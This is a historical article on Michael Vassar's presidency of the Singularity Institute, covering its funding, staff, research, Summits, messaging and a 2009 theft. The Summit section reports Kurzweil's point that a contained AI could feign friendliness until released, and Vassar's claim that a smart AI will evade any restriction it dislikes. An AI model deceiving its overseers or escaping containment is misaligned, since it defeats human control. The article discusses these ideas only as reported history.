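# Michael Vassar's appointment as president of the Singularity Institute in 2009

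## The institute before 2009 and the handover from Emerson to Vassar

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American nonprofit that worked on the promise and dangers of very advanced AI. In early 2009 Michael Vassar, a music licensing entrepreneur who had supported the institute since its founding, took over its management from Tyler Emerson and became its president. He held the post until January 2012, according to a biography on Edge, a website about science and ideas. A year after he left, the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

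The original name came from the "singularity", the point at which someone creates smarter-than-human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to predict. The institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004), listed genetic engineering, brain-computer interfaces and the emulation of scanned brains as possible routes to it besides AI. The institute had chosen AI because its staff expected AI to arrive before brain-computer interfaces and thought a small organization could do more to advance AI.

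### From building AI to making it safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a twenty-year-old AI researcher, founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on July 27, 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had already described the technologies and resources needed to reach the singularity and proposed an institution to pursue it. The new institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" on its Form 990, the public tax return of a US nonprofit. In 2001 it started work on its own programming language, Flare, with such a system in mind, but dropped the project within two years.

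"Friendly AI" was the institute's term for advanced AI whose goals agree with human values and stay that way as the AI improves itself, perhaps redesigning its own mind many times. Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen by default. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work from June 2001, he stressed that an AI would have neither empathy nor arrogance unless its programmers put them there. That summary comes from a blog's copy of the institute's Wikipedia article, *Yudkowsky* (2005), which is a weak source for dates (it puts the founding five days earlier) but useful on the institute's early thinking.

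So safety was part of the plan from the first year, but the order of work later changed. At some point between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky realized that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, which meant that the institute had to develop the theory of Friendly AI before writing the software. By May 2004 it had a written policy on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Emerson reported in the bulletin that the institute would not begin any project with a major potential for such risk until there was proof that the net result would be good for all of humanity.

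The institute still expected to write the software. In the same bulletin it described its design for a "seed AI", a first system able to improve itself, as close to completion, while "a great deal of work" remained on the safety theory. It was already recruiting programmers and had two confirmed team members, one of them Yudkowsky. The mission stated on its tax filings changed only partly. From 2007, and still when Vassar arrived, it was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and to foster a research community around it. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do.) The institute of 2008 had therefore not simply given up building AI to study its risks.

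### What Emerson built

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the readers of SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, that the institute needed an executive director and some "extremely bright programmers". According to the bulletin, Emerson became executive director on March 4, 2004, with responsibility for management, marketing, fundraising and planning. His task was to gather a larger and more cohesive community with the resources to develop Friendly AI. He had previously helped the futurist John Smart organize the first Accelerating Change Conference at Stanford.

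The institute had very little money. Its donor list for March and April 2004 had one gift of $7,000, one of $1,200, two of $200, and monthly pledges totaling $280. The institute was looking for people to match up to $10,000 in donations, and all of that money would go toward a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky.

Emerson changed this mostly by introducing the institute to wealthier people. In February 2005 it moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters already lived. The following winter the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 in donations, and in February 2006 he joined the board of advisors. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford. In its later announcement *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, the institute named Emerson, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as the event's founders. *The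 Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the longevity research site Fight Aging!, described the institute's change from a personal venture into a professional advocacy group since Emerson "took the reins". The post's author was sympathetic to the cause, but the institute's funding also suggests such a change.

The best outside account of that money is Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), which draws on the institute's tax filings. Reinhart found that public support had grown steadily, with a marked rise from 2006 that he attributed to big donors. In 2007 three people (Thiel, with $125,000, Robert Zahra, with $123,000, and Brian Cartmell, with $75,000) gave a total of $323,000. These gifts were of a different order of magnitude from those of 2004, but the donor base was narrow. 2008 was the only year between 2002 and 2009 in which the institute spent more than it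 took in. Reinhart thought it was spending a surplus left over from 2007, which seems plausible, but it also means that Vassar inherited smaller reserves than Emerson had a year earlier.

By the end of 2008 the Summit had run three times, most recently in San Jose on October 25. It had brought publicity but had not yet paid off in donations, as Yudkowsky (2008) conceded in *Singularity Summit 2008* when explaining why tickets now cost money.

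The research side had grown much less. Yudkowsky was a research fellow, and since 2006 he had put much of his effort into a long series of blog posts on rationality. In 2003 he had proposed a book on the subject as a way to attract the programmers he wanted. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, had been director of research since 2007, but his only work for the institute was on OpenCog, his open-source project to build AGI. The institute also had a new summer intern program, and a handful of other people contributed to particular projects. After almost five years under Emerson, it had a conference, a patron and a California address, but very few people were working on the theory that was supposed to come first.

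### The handover

Emerson was still at work in late October 2008. The computer scientist Dharmendra Modha spoke at that month's Summit, and two days later he praised Emerson, Susan Fonseca-Klein, Bruce Klein and others for organizing and running it in his post *Singularity Summit 2008* (Modha 2008). The next firm date is February 16, 2009, when Vassar introduced himself to the institute's supporters in a letter that is still on its website, MIRI's *Introducing Myself*.

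Vassar wrote that he had been taking over the management "over the last few weeks", so the handover probably began in January 2009, or perhaps at the very beginning of February. He asked prospective volunteers, donors and aspiring researchers to contact him from then on rather than Emerson. Timelines dates Emerson's departure only to "early" 2009, and the evidence does not allow a narrower date. Emerson may have stopped work before Vassar began, or the two may have overlapped.

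Emerson's reason for leaving is unknown. Vassar gave no reason in the letter, and no explanation from Emerson or the board has turned up. One may exist in correspondence or board minutes.

The change of title is just as unclear. Emerson had been executive director, while Vassar became president, and no board statement about the difference has turned up either. In November 2011 the institute appointed Luke Muehlhauser executive director while Vassar was still president, so by then it did not treat the titles as interchangeable. That does not show what the board intended in 2009, or whether it gave Vassar different powers from Emerson's.

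### Vassar's background

Emerson had come from organizing conferences, while Vassar came from business and, before that, laboratory science. Vassar had a degree in biochemistry and had worked in several labs and at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory. He had also served in the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan, earned an MBA at Drexel University and worked at Aon, an insurance and risk company. When he became president, he was leaving Sir Groovy, an online music licensing firm where he was founder and chief strategist. None of these jobs was in AI research or involved running a nonprofit. He planned to divide his time between Manhattan and Silicon Valley.

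His link to the institute's subject was his writing on technological risk, especially on molecular manufacturing, the still hypothetical technique of building products atom by atom with tiny machines. He and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had written an analysis of its dangers and possible defenses. In "Corporate Cornucopia", an essay for a task force of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, Vassar argued that molecular manufacturing would be the largest commercial opportunity in history because it could cheaply replace most durable goods. But he thought no company could count on keeping the profits, because the opportunity was so large and sudden, and the technology so easy to copy and so useful to armies. He therefore expected firms to develop it more slowly than its value would suggest. He also named human extinction among the risks it might affect, and saw this as a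 reason to prevent its unrestricted use. His reasoning was economic throughout, whereas Yudkowsky wrote about cognitive architecture and goal systems.

Vassar sat on the advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. According to the foundation's biography *Michael Vassar*, from shortly before his presidency, he worried about unfriendly AI and supported the institute's central plan, its Friendly AI proposal, but was "concerned about the realism of this approach." He did not mention this concern in his letter. The biography also says he had concluded that important progress would have to come from small groups of individuals, a view that favored organizations of the institute's size.

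Vassar had already raised money for the institute, though how much is unclear. In his letter he claimed "a major role in arranging matching funds" for its 2007 challenge grant, a drive in which large donors match what smaller donors give. The Lifeboat Foundation gave him more credit, writing that he "raised a $200,000 challenge grant" that summer. The $200,000 could be the amount the large donors pledged or the total including the smaller gifts. Reinhart's list of the big donors of 2007 doesn't settle how much of the credit was his, because it shows who gave but not who asked them. Vassar's own wording is more modest and safer to rely on. Even by that account, fundraising was the one part of the job he had already done for the institute.

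### The aims in the letter

Vassar attached no figures or deadlines to his plans, so they can be judged only by what each would have had to produce. He did not set a fundraising target, even though two of his aims would cost money every year. He also did not mention building an AI, although in 2004 the institute had called its future software project the centerpiece of its work. He wrote of the "potential and safety" of advanced AI and did not use the phrase "Friendly AI".

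Vassar said he would build on successes "such as the Singularity Summit". At a minimum, that meant holding a Summit in 2009 without Emerson, who had run the previous ones. Building on it should also mean a larger audience, better finances or more recruits. Some of the other organizers were busy elsewhere too. An August article on HuffPost (2009) thanked Fonseca-Klein and Klein for their work on the summer program of Singularity University, a separate organization.

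Vassar's second and broadest aim was to increase research, both inside the institute and among scholars outside it. He promised a rise in "output" as well as in capabilities, so the institute would have needed more researchers than the few it had in 2008 and more finished work from them.

He tied this to publication. His model was the two chapters Yudkowsky had contributed to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an edited volume from Oxford University Press. A fair test is whether more work of that kind appeared in books, journals or conference proceedings that people outside the institute's circle would read. Yudkowsky wrote his chapters in 2005 and the book came out in 2008. With a similar delay, a paper published in 2009 might have been started under Emerson, and work begun under Vassar might not appear until after 2010.

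Vassar also promised to communicate research progress better to supporters. Emerson had started a regular bulletin in 2004, but a bulletin can cover events and appeals without telling donors what the researchers have found. To keep his promise, Vassar would have had to publish dated reports on the research itself, including work that had stalled.

The most concrete item was forecasting software that would combine a user's judgments about future technologies and expose inconsistencies among them. Vassar wrote that the content and algorithms were complete and only the interface remained. The test of this item is whether the public got a working tool, and how soon.

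The next item was a survey of academic and non-academic experts on when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. This would have required a defined group of experts, a common set of questions and published results. A few conversations with sympathetic researchers would have revealed little about opinion in the field. Vassar said only that the institute "may" follow up with studies of the biases that affect how people reason about AI.

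He planned to "work vigorously" to find promising scholars outside the institute and support them with grants. His example was Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, whose thesis "Machine Super-Intelligence" had won a prize from the institute's Canadian branch. A grant program, unlike a prize, pays for work in advance, so it needs a budget and someone able to pick good proposals. Evidence of its success would be a list of recipients and the papers they would not otherwise have written.

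Vassar's last aim was to recruit research fellows and use them well. In 2004, under Emerson, the institute had advertised for programmers to join a development team. Vassar wanted people to think and publish, which probably widened the field of candidates, but the institute had just run a deficit. Reinhart later singled out the high cost of top programmers and academics as a problem the institute would have to address. To meet this aim, Vassar needed to hire new fellows, secure enough steady income to keep them, and have some sign in their published work that the institute had used them well.

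## Changes in research, staff and recruitment

In 2008 the institute was paying programmers to work on Goertzel's OpenCog. The institute's support for the project faded after Vassar took over, and no other AGI software project replaced it. OpenCog was the main part of Emerson's research program that did not continue under Vassar.

### OpenCog and Goertzel's title

OpenCog offered researchers and programmers a common platform for building and sharing AI programs. The project's wiki, *The Open Cognition Project*, gave the long-term goal as speeding up the development of "beneficial AGI", including tools for making it safe. The platform had a shared store of knowledge and a server that scheduled plug-in algorithms so that, for example, a reasoning program and a learning program could work on the same information. Goertzel and his colleagues also had a design for a complete AGI, OpenCogPrime,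 to run on the platform.

The institute and Goertzel's AI company, Novamente, were OpenCog's founding sponsors. From January 2008 the institute paid for a full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt. Novamente contributed staff and a large body of code that it had written between 2001 and 2007. That summer Google paid another 11 students to work on OpenCog and a related project. Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) reports that the most successful students had chosen a piece of work small enough to finish in a summer. In October about 30 people came to a developers' meeting near the Singularity Summit. The effort was small by software industry standards but large for the institute.

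Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, recalled that his relationship with the institute "diminished substantially" when Emerson passed the leadership to Vassar. Once the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, his title of director of research no longer matched anything he did, and "after a bit of delay" he gave it up. Timelines dates this to 2010. He still held the title when he spoke at the October 2009 Summit, so the change took at least much of a year. Most of the post argues against the institute's view of AI risk, but he wrote warmly about his time there. He stayed on as an advisor and said he enjoyed serving with Vassar on the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organization.

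Yudkowsky was later much more dismissive, objecting in an online discussion to a description of Goertzel as a former researcher at the institute. He wrote that Goertzel had never drawn a salary and had long opposed the institute's ideas, and that Emerson had simply once thought one of Goertzel's projects worth funding. When someone replied that the title of director of research was bound to confuse people, Yudkowsky was willing to call it a mistake on Emerson's part.

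Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagree less about the facts than about how much they mattered. Neither claims that Goertzel ran the institute's other research, and Goertzel said during his tenure that his job was to develop a separate AGI program to complement Yudkowsky's. Goertzel's lack of a salary proves little, because the institute's money went to Gama and Pitt. But Yudkowsky's version makes the arrangement sound more casual than it was. The institute was a founding sponsor of OpenCog and kept Goertzel, who led the project, as its director of research from 2007 to 2010.

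It is less clear who ended the arrangement. Goertzel attributed the decision to the institute without naming Vassar. OpenCog had lost its sponsor when Emerson left, Yudkowsky had no faith in it, and the institute had just run a deficit, so Vassar may have needed only to let the funding lapse.

### The new mission statement

The institute's official purpose changed more slowly. On the Form 990 for 2009, Vassar's first year, the mission still began with developing AGI itself. For 2010, according to Timelines, the institute changed this to developing "the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Its aim of fostering a research community focused on AGI and on "Safe and Friendly" AI changed to fostering one focused on "safe" AGI. It also added the aim to "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances."

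The word "theory" fits both the withdrawal from OpenCog and the order of work Yudkowsky had favored since the early 2000s. "Particulars" could also cover the design of an actual system, and the staff had not given up on building one. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute. They told him they were still laying the groundwork for building a Friendly AI, a project that could one day cost several million dollars a year. One of their main theoretical questions was how a system could keep rewriting its own code while keeping the same overall goal.

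Yudkowsky could have written most of the new mission at any time since 2004. The last clause looks most like Vassar, who had come to the subject through the dangers of nanotechnology, but that is only a guess from his earlier writing, since nothing shows who drafted it. The institute used the same wording for 2011 and 2012.

### The Uncertain Future

The institute finished one piece of software in Vassar's first year, a forecasting website named The Uncertain Future. Work on it began in 2008, before he became president, and he described it in his February 2009 letter as complete except for its interface. The site first appeared around October 2009, and a beta version was announced on December 12. The institute made the code open source in February 2011.

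The site was meant to help people build a consistent forecast of how advanced technology would affect civilization over the next century. It broke a large question, such as when human-level AI will arrive, into smaller ones that bear on the answer. Users entered a probability for each event. Where one event depended on another, they estimated how likely the second was if the first happened. The software combined these estimates into an overall forecast, which users could compare with the answer they would have given directly.

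An invented example shows how this exposes a contradiction. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that progress in computing continues, and a 60% chance that, if it does, someone will emulate a human brain in software by 2060. The overall chance of emulation by 2060 must then be at least 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. It could be as high as 68%, if emulation were certain even when computing stalls. So a user who also puts the overall chance at 30% has made a mistake somewhere. To keep both the 30% and the 80%, the user would have to cut the 60% to 37.5% or less.

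A consistent forecast can still be badly wrong, because the calculation compares the user's answers only with one another. The result also depends on which events the designers chose to link. Still, people who predict when AI will arrive often give a single date with no visible reasoning, and the tool at least made them state their assumptions.

### Less Wrong and the Visiting Fellows

The institute's recruitment changed more than its research did. In the summer of 2009, a year after it had its first summer interns, it brought 15 people to a large house in Santa Clara, California, to live together and work on projects meant to reduce existential risk. One of them, a software developer from Sweden, spent five weeks of vacation there. The group's work included The Uncertain Future, the Summit's website, and papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton, two others in the institute's circle.

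That December the institute opened the arrangement to applicants all year round as the Visiting Fellows program. Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, asked for capable people who seriously aspired to rationality and were "passionate about reducing existential risk." Anna Salamon was a research fellow at the institute. Her list of current projects included:

- research on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and on other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI"
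- academic papers on questions such as how quickly an AI might improve itself
- popular articles and videos about the risks of AI
- planning for a popular book
- editing and publicizing The Uncertain Future

She also listed skills that would help an applicant, such as management experience, a legal background, web design and academic publications. The list included programming, but only for "non-AI" projects. Five years earlier, the institute had advertised for programmers to build a seed AI.

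The fellows' work was more varied than the list suggests. One who spent a month there around the 2010 Summit taught someone to program in C, helped with a grant application to the National Science Foundation, proofread other people's drafts and helped prepare the conference. The fellow also drafted a paper on how AI is affected by Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. The institute told applicants in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) that helping at the Summit was a regular part of the summer program. The fellows were therefore both trainee researchers and cheap general labor for an organization with few permanent staff.

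At first the institute paid for room, board and, if needed, airfare, but offered no stipend. A prospective applicant pointed out that a month without salary would be hard to manage. The terms probably favored students and people with savings over mid-career researchers, though no breakdown of applicants is available to confirm this.

By February 2011 some participants were also receiving $1,500 a month. Karnofsky's notes are inconsistent about whether this was all the fellows or only Murray, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk. The whole program cost about $15,000 a month. Over a year that would be $180,000, more than a third of the institute's estimated spending of $500,000, although both figures were rough. The staff told Karnofsky that the program had "almost paid for itself" in donations, but gave no numbers. They planned to end it in that form in March 2011 and run a "Rationality Bootcamp"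 in the summer instead.

Many of the fellows came from Less Wrong, the community site on rationality that Yudkowsky had started in February 2009 and seeded with his earlier blog posts. On its page about its 2009 accomplishments, which Timelines quotes, the institute described the site as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reported that many participants had first discovered the institute there. Salamon referred to the whole summer group of 2009 as "Less Wrongers." Yudkowsky's old plan to recruit by writing about rationality was working, although it was bringing in a wider mix of people than the programmers he had wanted.

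One reader of Salamon's call asked why an organization with such a difficult technical goal would recruit from a mostly amateur site rather than from Google, Intel or IBM. Someone on the institute's side replied that the professional skills it needed did not exist yet, so it had to look for talented people who learned quickly. That was a fair point about Friendly AI theory, which had almost no specialists, but a weaker one about the academic papers on Salamon's list, for which research and publishing experience would have helped and Salamon herself was asking for it.

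Vassar's part in these changes is hard to isolate. He had promised to recruit research fellows and use them well, and the year-round program began in his first year. But the intern program dated from Emerson's time, Less Wrong was Yudkowsky's, and Salamon wrote the call for fellows and took the first applications. Yudkowsky had no part in running the fellowships. Vassar can fairly take credit for leading the institute while it turned a summer program into a permanent one, and for letting it spend a large share of its small budget on the program.

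### Staff

The institute mostly filled its posts with people it already knew. The table draws on Timelines, Reinhart and Karnofsky, and, for Murray's resignation, on Luke Muehlhauser's *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*.

| Person | Roles and dates |
|---|---|
| Michael Anissimov | Advocacy director from April 2004; media director from early 2009 |
| Anna Salamon | Research fellow by 2009; full-time employee in February 2011 |
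| Amy Willey | Intern from September 2009; chief compliance officer from December 2009; chief operating officer from April 2010 |
| Peter de Blanc | Visiting Fellow in 2009; research fellow by February 2011 |
| Jasen Murray | Head of the Visiting Fellows program by February 2011; resigned at the end of summer 2011 |

Anissimov may have left after 2004 and come back, or he may only have changed jobs. Willey rose fastest, going from intern to chief operating officer in about seven months, partly because she had uncovered a theft from the institute in November 2009. From 2010 she was also executive producer of the Summit.

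The research staff grew more slowly. In early 2011 Salamon and Shulman were trying to publish the institute's ideas in academia, de Blanc was writing papers for an AGI conference, and Rayhawk had been surveying the literature on AGI. Yudkowsky was turning his blog posts on rationality into two books. The institute had more people doing research than in 2008, when Yudkowsky had worked on the theory almost alone, but much of the new effort went into explaining its existing ideas.

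### The papers and talks of 2009

Vassar had promised more research output. For 2009, his first year as president, Reinhart reproduced the institute's list of ten papers and talks, nine of which were conference presentations.

| Venue | Items | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, July | 2 papers | Rayhawk, Salamon, Tom McCabe, Rolf Nelson and Anissimov; Shulman |
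| Asia-Pacific Conference on Computing and Philosophy, October | 2 papers | Shulman and Henrik Jonsson; Shulman and Tarleton |
| Santa Fe Institute conference on forecasting | 1 invited talk | Salamon |
| Singularity Summit, October | 4 talks | Salamon (2), Goertzel, Yudkowsky |
| No venue listed | 1 paper | de Blanc |

Four of the nine presentations were at the institute's own Summit, and the other five were to outside audiences. Shulman wrote or co-wrote three of the four conference papers. One was on arms control and "intelligence explosions", in which an AI rapidly makes itself smarter, and the other two were on machine ethics. The paper by Rayhawk and four co-authors was about replacing stories of the future of AI with probability distributions, the same general approach as The Uncertain Future. De Blanc's was a mathematical paper on expected utility in an idealized, universal AI.

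This was a respectable start for an organization that had so few researchers a year earlier. It fell short of the standard in Vassar's letter, since the list has no book chapters or journal articles, and it also lacks the survey of experts he had announced. In February 2011 the staff were still describing publication in traditional journals as a challenge they had set themselves. Some of the credit for 2009 may belong to Emerson's time, since the first two papers were ready for a conference only five months after Vassar introduced himself.

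### The Persistent Problems Group

By early 2011, Vassar's own main project was a plan to set up a "Persistent Problems Group", which had little to do with AI. He wanted a panel of well-known experts to review the academic literature on practical questions that interest many people but remain poorly understood. His example was diet and nutrition. The staff told Karnofsky that the panel would help the public see what the research had and had not established. They said it would also show that "skill at making sense of the world" existed, and so be evidence of the institute's general competence.

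Murray understood the plan to be more ambitious than literature reviews, and wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's notes that the group would also do experiments. Established experts would collaborate part-time or remotely, while promising young scientists would work full-time, free from teaching and grant applications. This resembles Vassar's earlier belief that important progress would have to come from small groups.

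The idea still needed funding in February 2011, and the staff did not know whether it would operate as part of the institute. They said Vassar wanted to move the institute toward organizing good thinkers to solve important problems beyond AI. A group studying nutrition would have been hard to justify under the 2009 mission, and only somewhat easier under the broader 2010 mission, which was still about surviving new technology. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky and Salamon were trying to win readers and academic respect for the institute's work on AI and rationality, so the president and the senior researchers no longer shared a main focus.

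## The Singularity Summit, public messaging and money

Vassar's first large public act as president was the fourth Singularity Summit, held on October 3 and 4, 2009. The first three had been in the San Francisco Bay Area, but this one was at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural center in Manhattan. In KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), a news item on Kurzweil's website, Vassar said the move would open the event to people from the East Coast and Europe. He also planned to spend part of his time in Manhattan, which may have made the choice easier.

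Myers (2009) reported in the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence* that more than 800 people attended the summit. Ronald Bailey estimated about 900 in Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?* Two hedge fund managers told Myers they had flown in from London just for the weekend because the singularity was vital to their long-term investments.

A weekend ticket cost $498, but many people paid much less. Aaronson (2009), in *The Singularity*, told readers of his computer science blog that his friend Vassar would let them in for half price. Anyone who referred five non-students got in free. The institute's conference income for 2009 was $194,686. Even if none of that came from sponsors, it averages only about $243 for each of 800 attendees, though some of them were probably speakers and journalists.

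### The program and its reception

Vassar told KurzweilAI that this Summit would cover more topics than earlier ones, including consciousness, life extension, quantum computing and the future of the scientific method. Kurzweil spoke twice about exponential progress in information technology. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed mind uploading, Thiel discussed economics, and a talk on robotic cars was popular with the audience. Only a handful of the about 30 talks and panels dealt with the dangers of AI.

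Salamon's opening talk was one of that handful. She warned that a smarter-than-human AI might get rid of people because it could make better use of their matter for its own goals. Chalmers suggested starting such an AI inside a sealed computing environment and letting it out only if it was nice. Kurzweil objected that people would have to look inside to find out. The AI would then become aware of them and could pretend to be friendly until they released it. So the institute's central problem got a serious discussion from two speakers who were not on its research staff.

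The audience was less worried about AI risk. Thiel asked for a show of hands on which of seven scenarios people feared most, and Bailey estimated the results by eye. About 5% chose a singularity in which robots kill everyone, against 30% for biological terrorism, 25% for nuclear war and 30% for a singularity that takes too long to arrive. His estimates for all seven add up to 110%, so they are only rough. Thiel, the institute's most important donor, said his own main worry was that the singularity would take too long, because rich countries needed fast technological progress to keep their economies growing. A vote on the greatest fear doesn't show how many people took AI risk seriously as one danger among several, but most of this audience had not come because they feared AI.

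Ari Schulman covered the weekend for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal that is often critical of transhumanism. He found the first day's talks mostly dry, too short and too technical, though he thought Chalmers had gone straight to the main issues. His retrospective, which a blogger reprinted at length in *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009), was harsher. He complained of "celebrity worship" and too few chances to ask questions, and argued that the organizers had copied the format of an academic conference for what was really a movement. But he praised them for keeping almost everything on schedule.

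Vassar moderated the closing panel, with Yudkowsky, Thiel and the anti-aging researcher Aubrey de Grey. According to The New Atlantis, he asked them when they had realized they wanted to change the world, and what they would be working on if not the singularity. Schulman thought these questions were about personalities rather than ideas.

Khan enjoyed the same panel, and in *Singularity Summit 2009*, a post on his Discover magazine blog, he recalled Vassar joking that a cure for AIDS would come if the physicist Ed Witten caught HIV. Khan was sympathetic and already knew Salamon, and he liked several of the technical talks, especially Jürgen Schmidhuber's on curiosity and creativity. But he wrote that he went to the Summit mostly to socialize, and that the people he met in bars would stay with him more than the talks. Schulman had also noticed that the attendees were most excited during the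 breaks. The two men differed mainly on whether this was a fault. It was probably an advantage for an institute that wanted recruits and donors.

### Messages for different audiences

On the Singularity Summit (2009) website, the institute advertised a conference on "increasing intelligence and accelerating change." *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*, the full press release that McCabe (2009) sent to the SL4 mailing list, introduced eight speakers, none of them from the institute's staff. In it, the institute described its work as studying "the benefits and risks of advanced technologies." The release used the words "artificial intelligence" only in the name of Schmidhuber's employer and did not mention extinction.

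Two months after the Summit, the institute wrote to potential donors in quite different terms. In MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge*, it offered "unusually good philanthropic returns", which it defined as better odds of a positive singularity and "lesser odds of human extinction." It also explained Friendly AI and named it as a core aim. The two messages are compatible, and the institute believed both, but someone who knew it only from the Summit's publicity would not have learned what its staff feared most.

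Vassar was much blunter in interviews than the press release had been. He told Myers that after the singularity people would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world." A year later, at the reception before the 2010 Summit in San Francisco, he told the reporter for The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* that either robots would kill you and everyone you love, or you would live forever. He added that very clever people could make a strong case for either. The reporter noticed "a hint of mischief", but the remark also fairly summarizes the stakes as the institute saw them. It leaves out any future in which AI is merely useful or takes a very long time to arrive. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who spoke at that Summit and later co-founded DeepMind, told the same reporter that AI was still very far from being dangerous.

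Vassar gave his most detailed public explanation of Friendly AI in *SGU Episode 218* (2009), an interview on the podcast The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe from the week before the New York Summit. He began by listing prominent scientists who had spoken at past Summits. Later the host asked how people could constrain a self-improving AI so that it did not turn against them. Vassar replied, "You never constrain a god," and called constraint in the most general sense "suicide." He said the designers should instead give the AI the right goals from the start, because an AI smart enough to get around a restriction will do so if it wants to.

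The host replied that an AI with harmless goals might acquire harmful ones as it rewrote itself. Vassar answered that a change of goals would never count as an improvement for a single AI that had no randomness and did not start from a human mind. He said an AI that wanted ice cream would not come to want chocolate candy, however smart it became. The host pointed out that it might still decide to make the ice cream out of human brains. Vassar agreed and said the AI therefore had to want whatever humans value, which it would probably have to learn by examining human brains.

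Vassar clearly explained here why the institute preferred good goals to restrictions, but he was more confident than its research justified. In 2011 the staff were still working on how to keep an AI's goals stable. His references to gods and suicide also probably made the idea sound stranger to a skeptical audience than it needed to.

### Confusion with Singularity University

The institute also had trouble explaining to the public what it was. Singularity University launched on February 2, 2009, two weeks before Vassar's letter to supporters. Lifeboat Foundation's *Singularity University* (2009) described it as a school for futurists, headed by Kurzweil and backed by Google and NASA. It would offer courses on biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI at a NASA research center in Silicon Valley. The school was separate from the institute and had a different purpose, but they shared a word in their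 names and some of the same people were involved in both. Kurzweil was also a director of the institute and the Summit's best-known speaker. Goertzel was among the school's faculty and advisors, and Fonseca-Klein, who had helped organize the 2008 Summit, was its chief of staff.

The institute did little to distinguish itself from Singularity University. In its July press release, it introduced Kurzweil as a co-founder of the university without explaining how the two organizations were related. In a Scientific American article on the New York Summit, the science writer Carl Zimmer mentioned Kurzweil's roles at the university and the institute in successive sentences.

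Vassar tried to correct a related mistake in September. A blogger at Weird Things (2009) had included the Summit in a post about how Kurzweil made money from futurism. Vassar objected that the Summit did not belong to one of Kurzweil's organizations and did not sell advice on immortality. The blogger replied that Kurzweil sat on the institute's board, had his photograph directly below Vassar's on its website, and appeared in all of the Summit's advertising. Vassar was right about who ran the event, but he had no good answer for why the institute featured Kurzweil so heavily if he wanted to distance it from him. Kurzweil's prominence helped sell tickets, but it also naturally led people to think the Summit was his.

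The problem ended only after Vassar left. According to Timelines, after the 2012 Summit the institute gave up the name "Singularity" and sold the Summit to Singularity University.

### Income in 2009 and the theft

The institute's gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794, according to an email from Willey to Karnofsky. Gifts accounted for $432,139 (68%), and the Summit for almost all of the rest. Most of the Summit income was spent on the event itself.

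In November 2009 the institute discovered that a contractor with access to its accounts had apparently been stealing from it. It reported a loss of $118,803 on its tax return, more than a quarter of the year's gifts. An early report had put the loss at about $51,000, so the institute probably found the rest later. In December Vassar emailed supporters that the person had taken advantage of the institute's trust and that he could not say much while legal action was pending. The institute pressed criminal charges instead of bringing a civil suit, partly to deter others. In the spring of 2011 the case was still open and the institute had recovered little of the money.

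By then the institute had tightened its controls. Only the president and the chief operating officer could still use the accounts in the way the contractor had. Board members could check bank transactions online at any time and reviewed them together at monthly meetings. The board had largely changed and now consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors, so donors, who had the most reason to care about the money, held a majority.

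These measures were sensible but basic, and the institute could have taken them before the theft. It still had no independent audit, which California requires only of charities that take in at least $2 million a year. The board deserves some credit for openness. Someone at the institute later wrote that the board had decided to report the theft even though it expected donors to punish it for doing so.

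### The 2010 Singularity Research Challenge

The December 2009 appeal came weeks after the theft was discovered. Five sponsors (Edwin Evans, Rolf Nelson, Henrik Jonsson, Jason Joachim and Robert Lecnik) offered to match donations up to $100,000 until February 28, 2010, which would give the institute $200,000 for the year's work. Nelson and Jonsson already worked with the institute, and each had co-written one of its conference papers in 2009. The institute reached the goal by the deadline, as MIRI announced on its blog. The theft had not scared off its supporters, although it's not clear how many knew about it.

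As a new feature of the campaign, the institute published a list of grant proposals, mostly for papers, and let each donor put a gift toward one of them. Once a proposal was fully funded, the institute was publicly committed to carrying it out. It would pay for some of the others from its general fund, but many would not go ahead. This could have let donors hold the institute to particular results, which Vassar's letter of February 2009 had not done.

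Few donors used it. Carl Shulman later reported that they had specifically funded only two papers and that most of the money had gone into the general fund. People mostly weren't interested in choosing projects.

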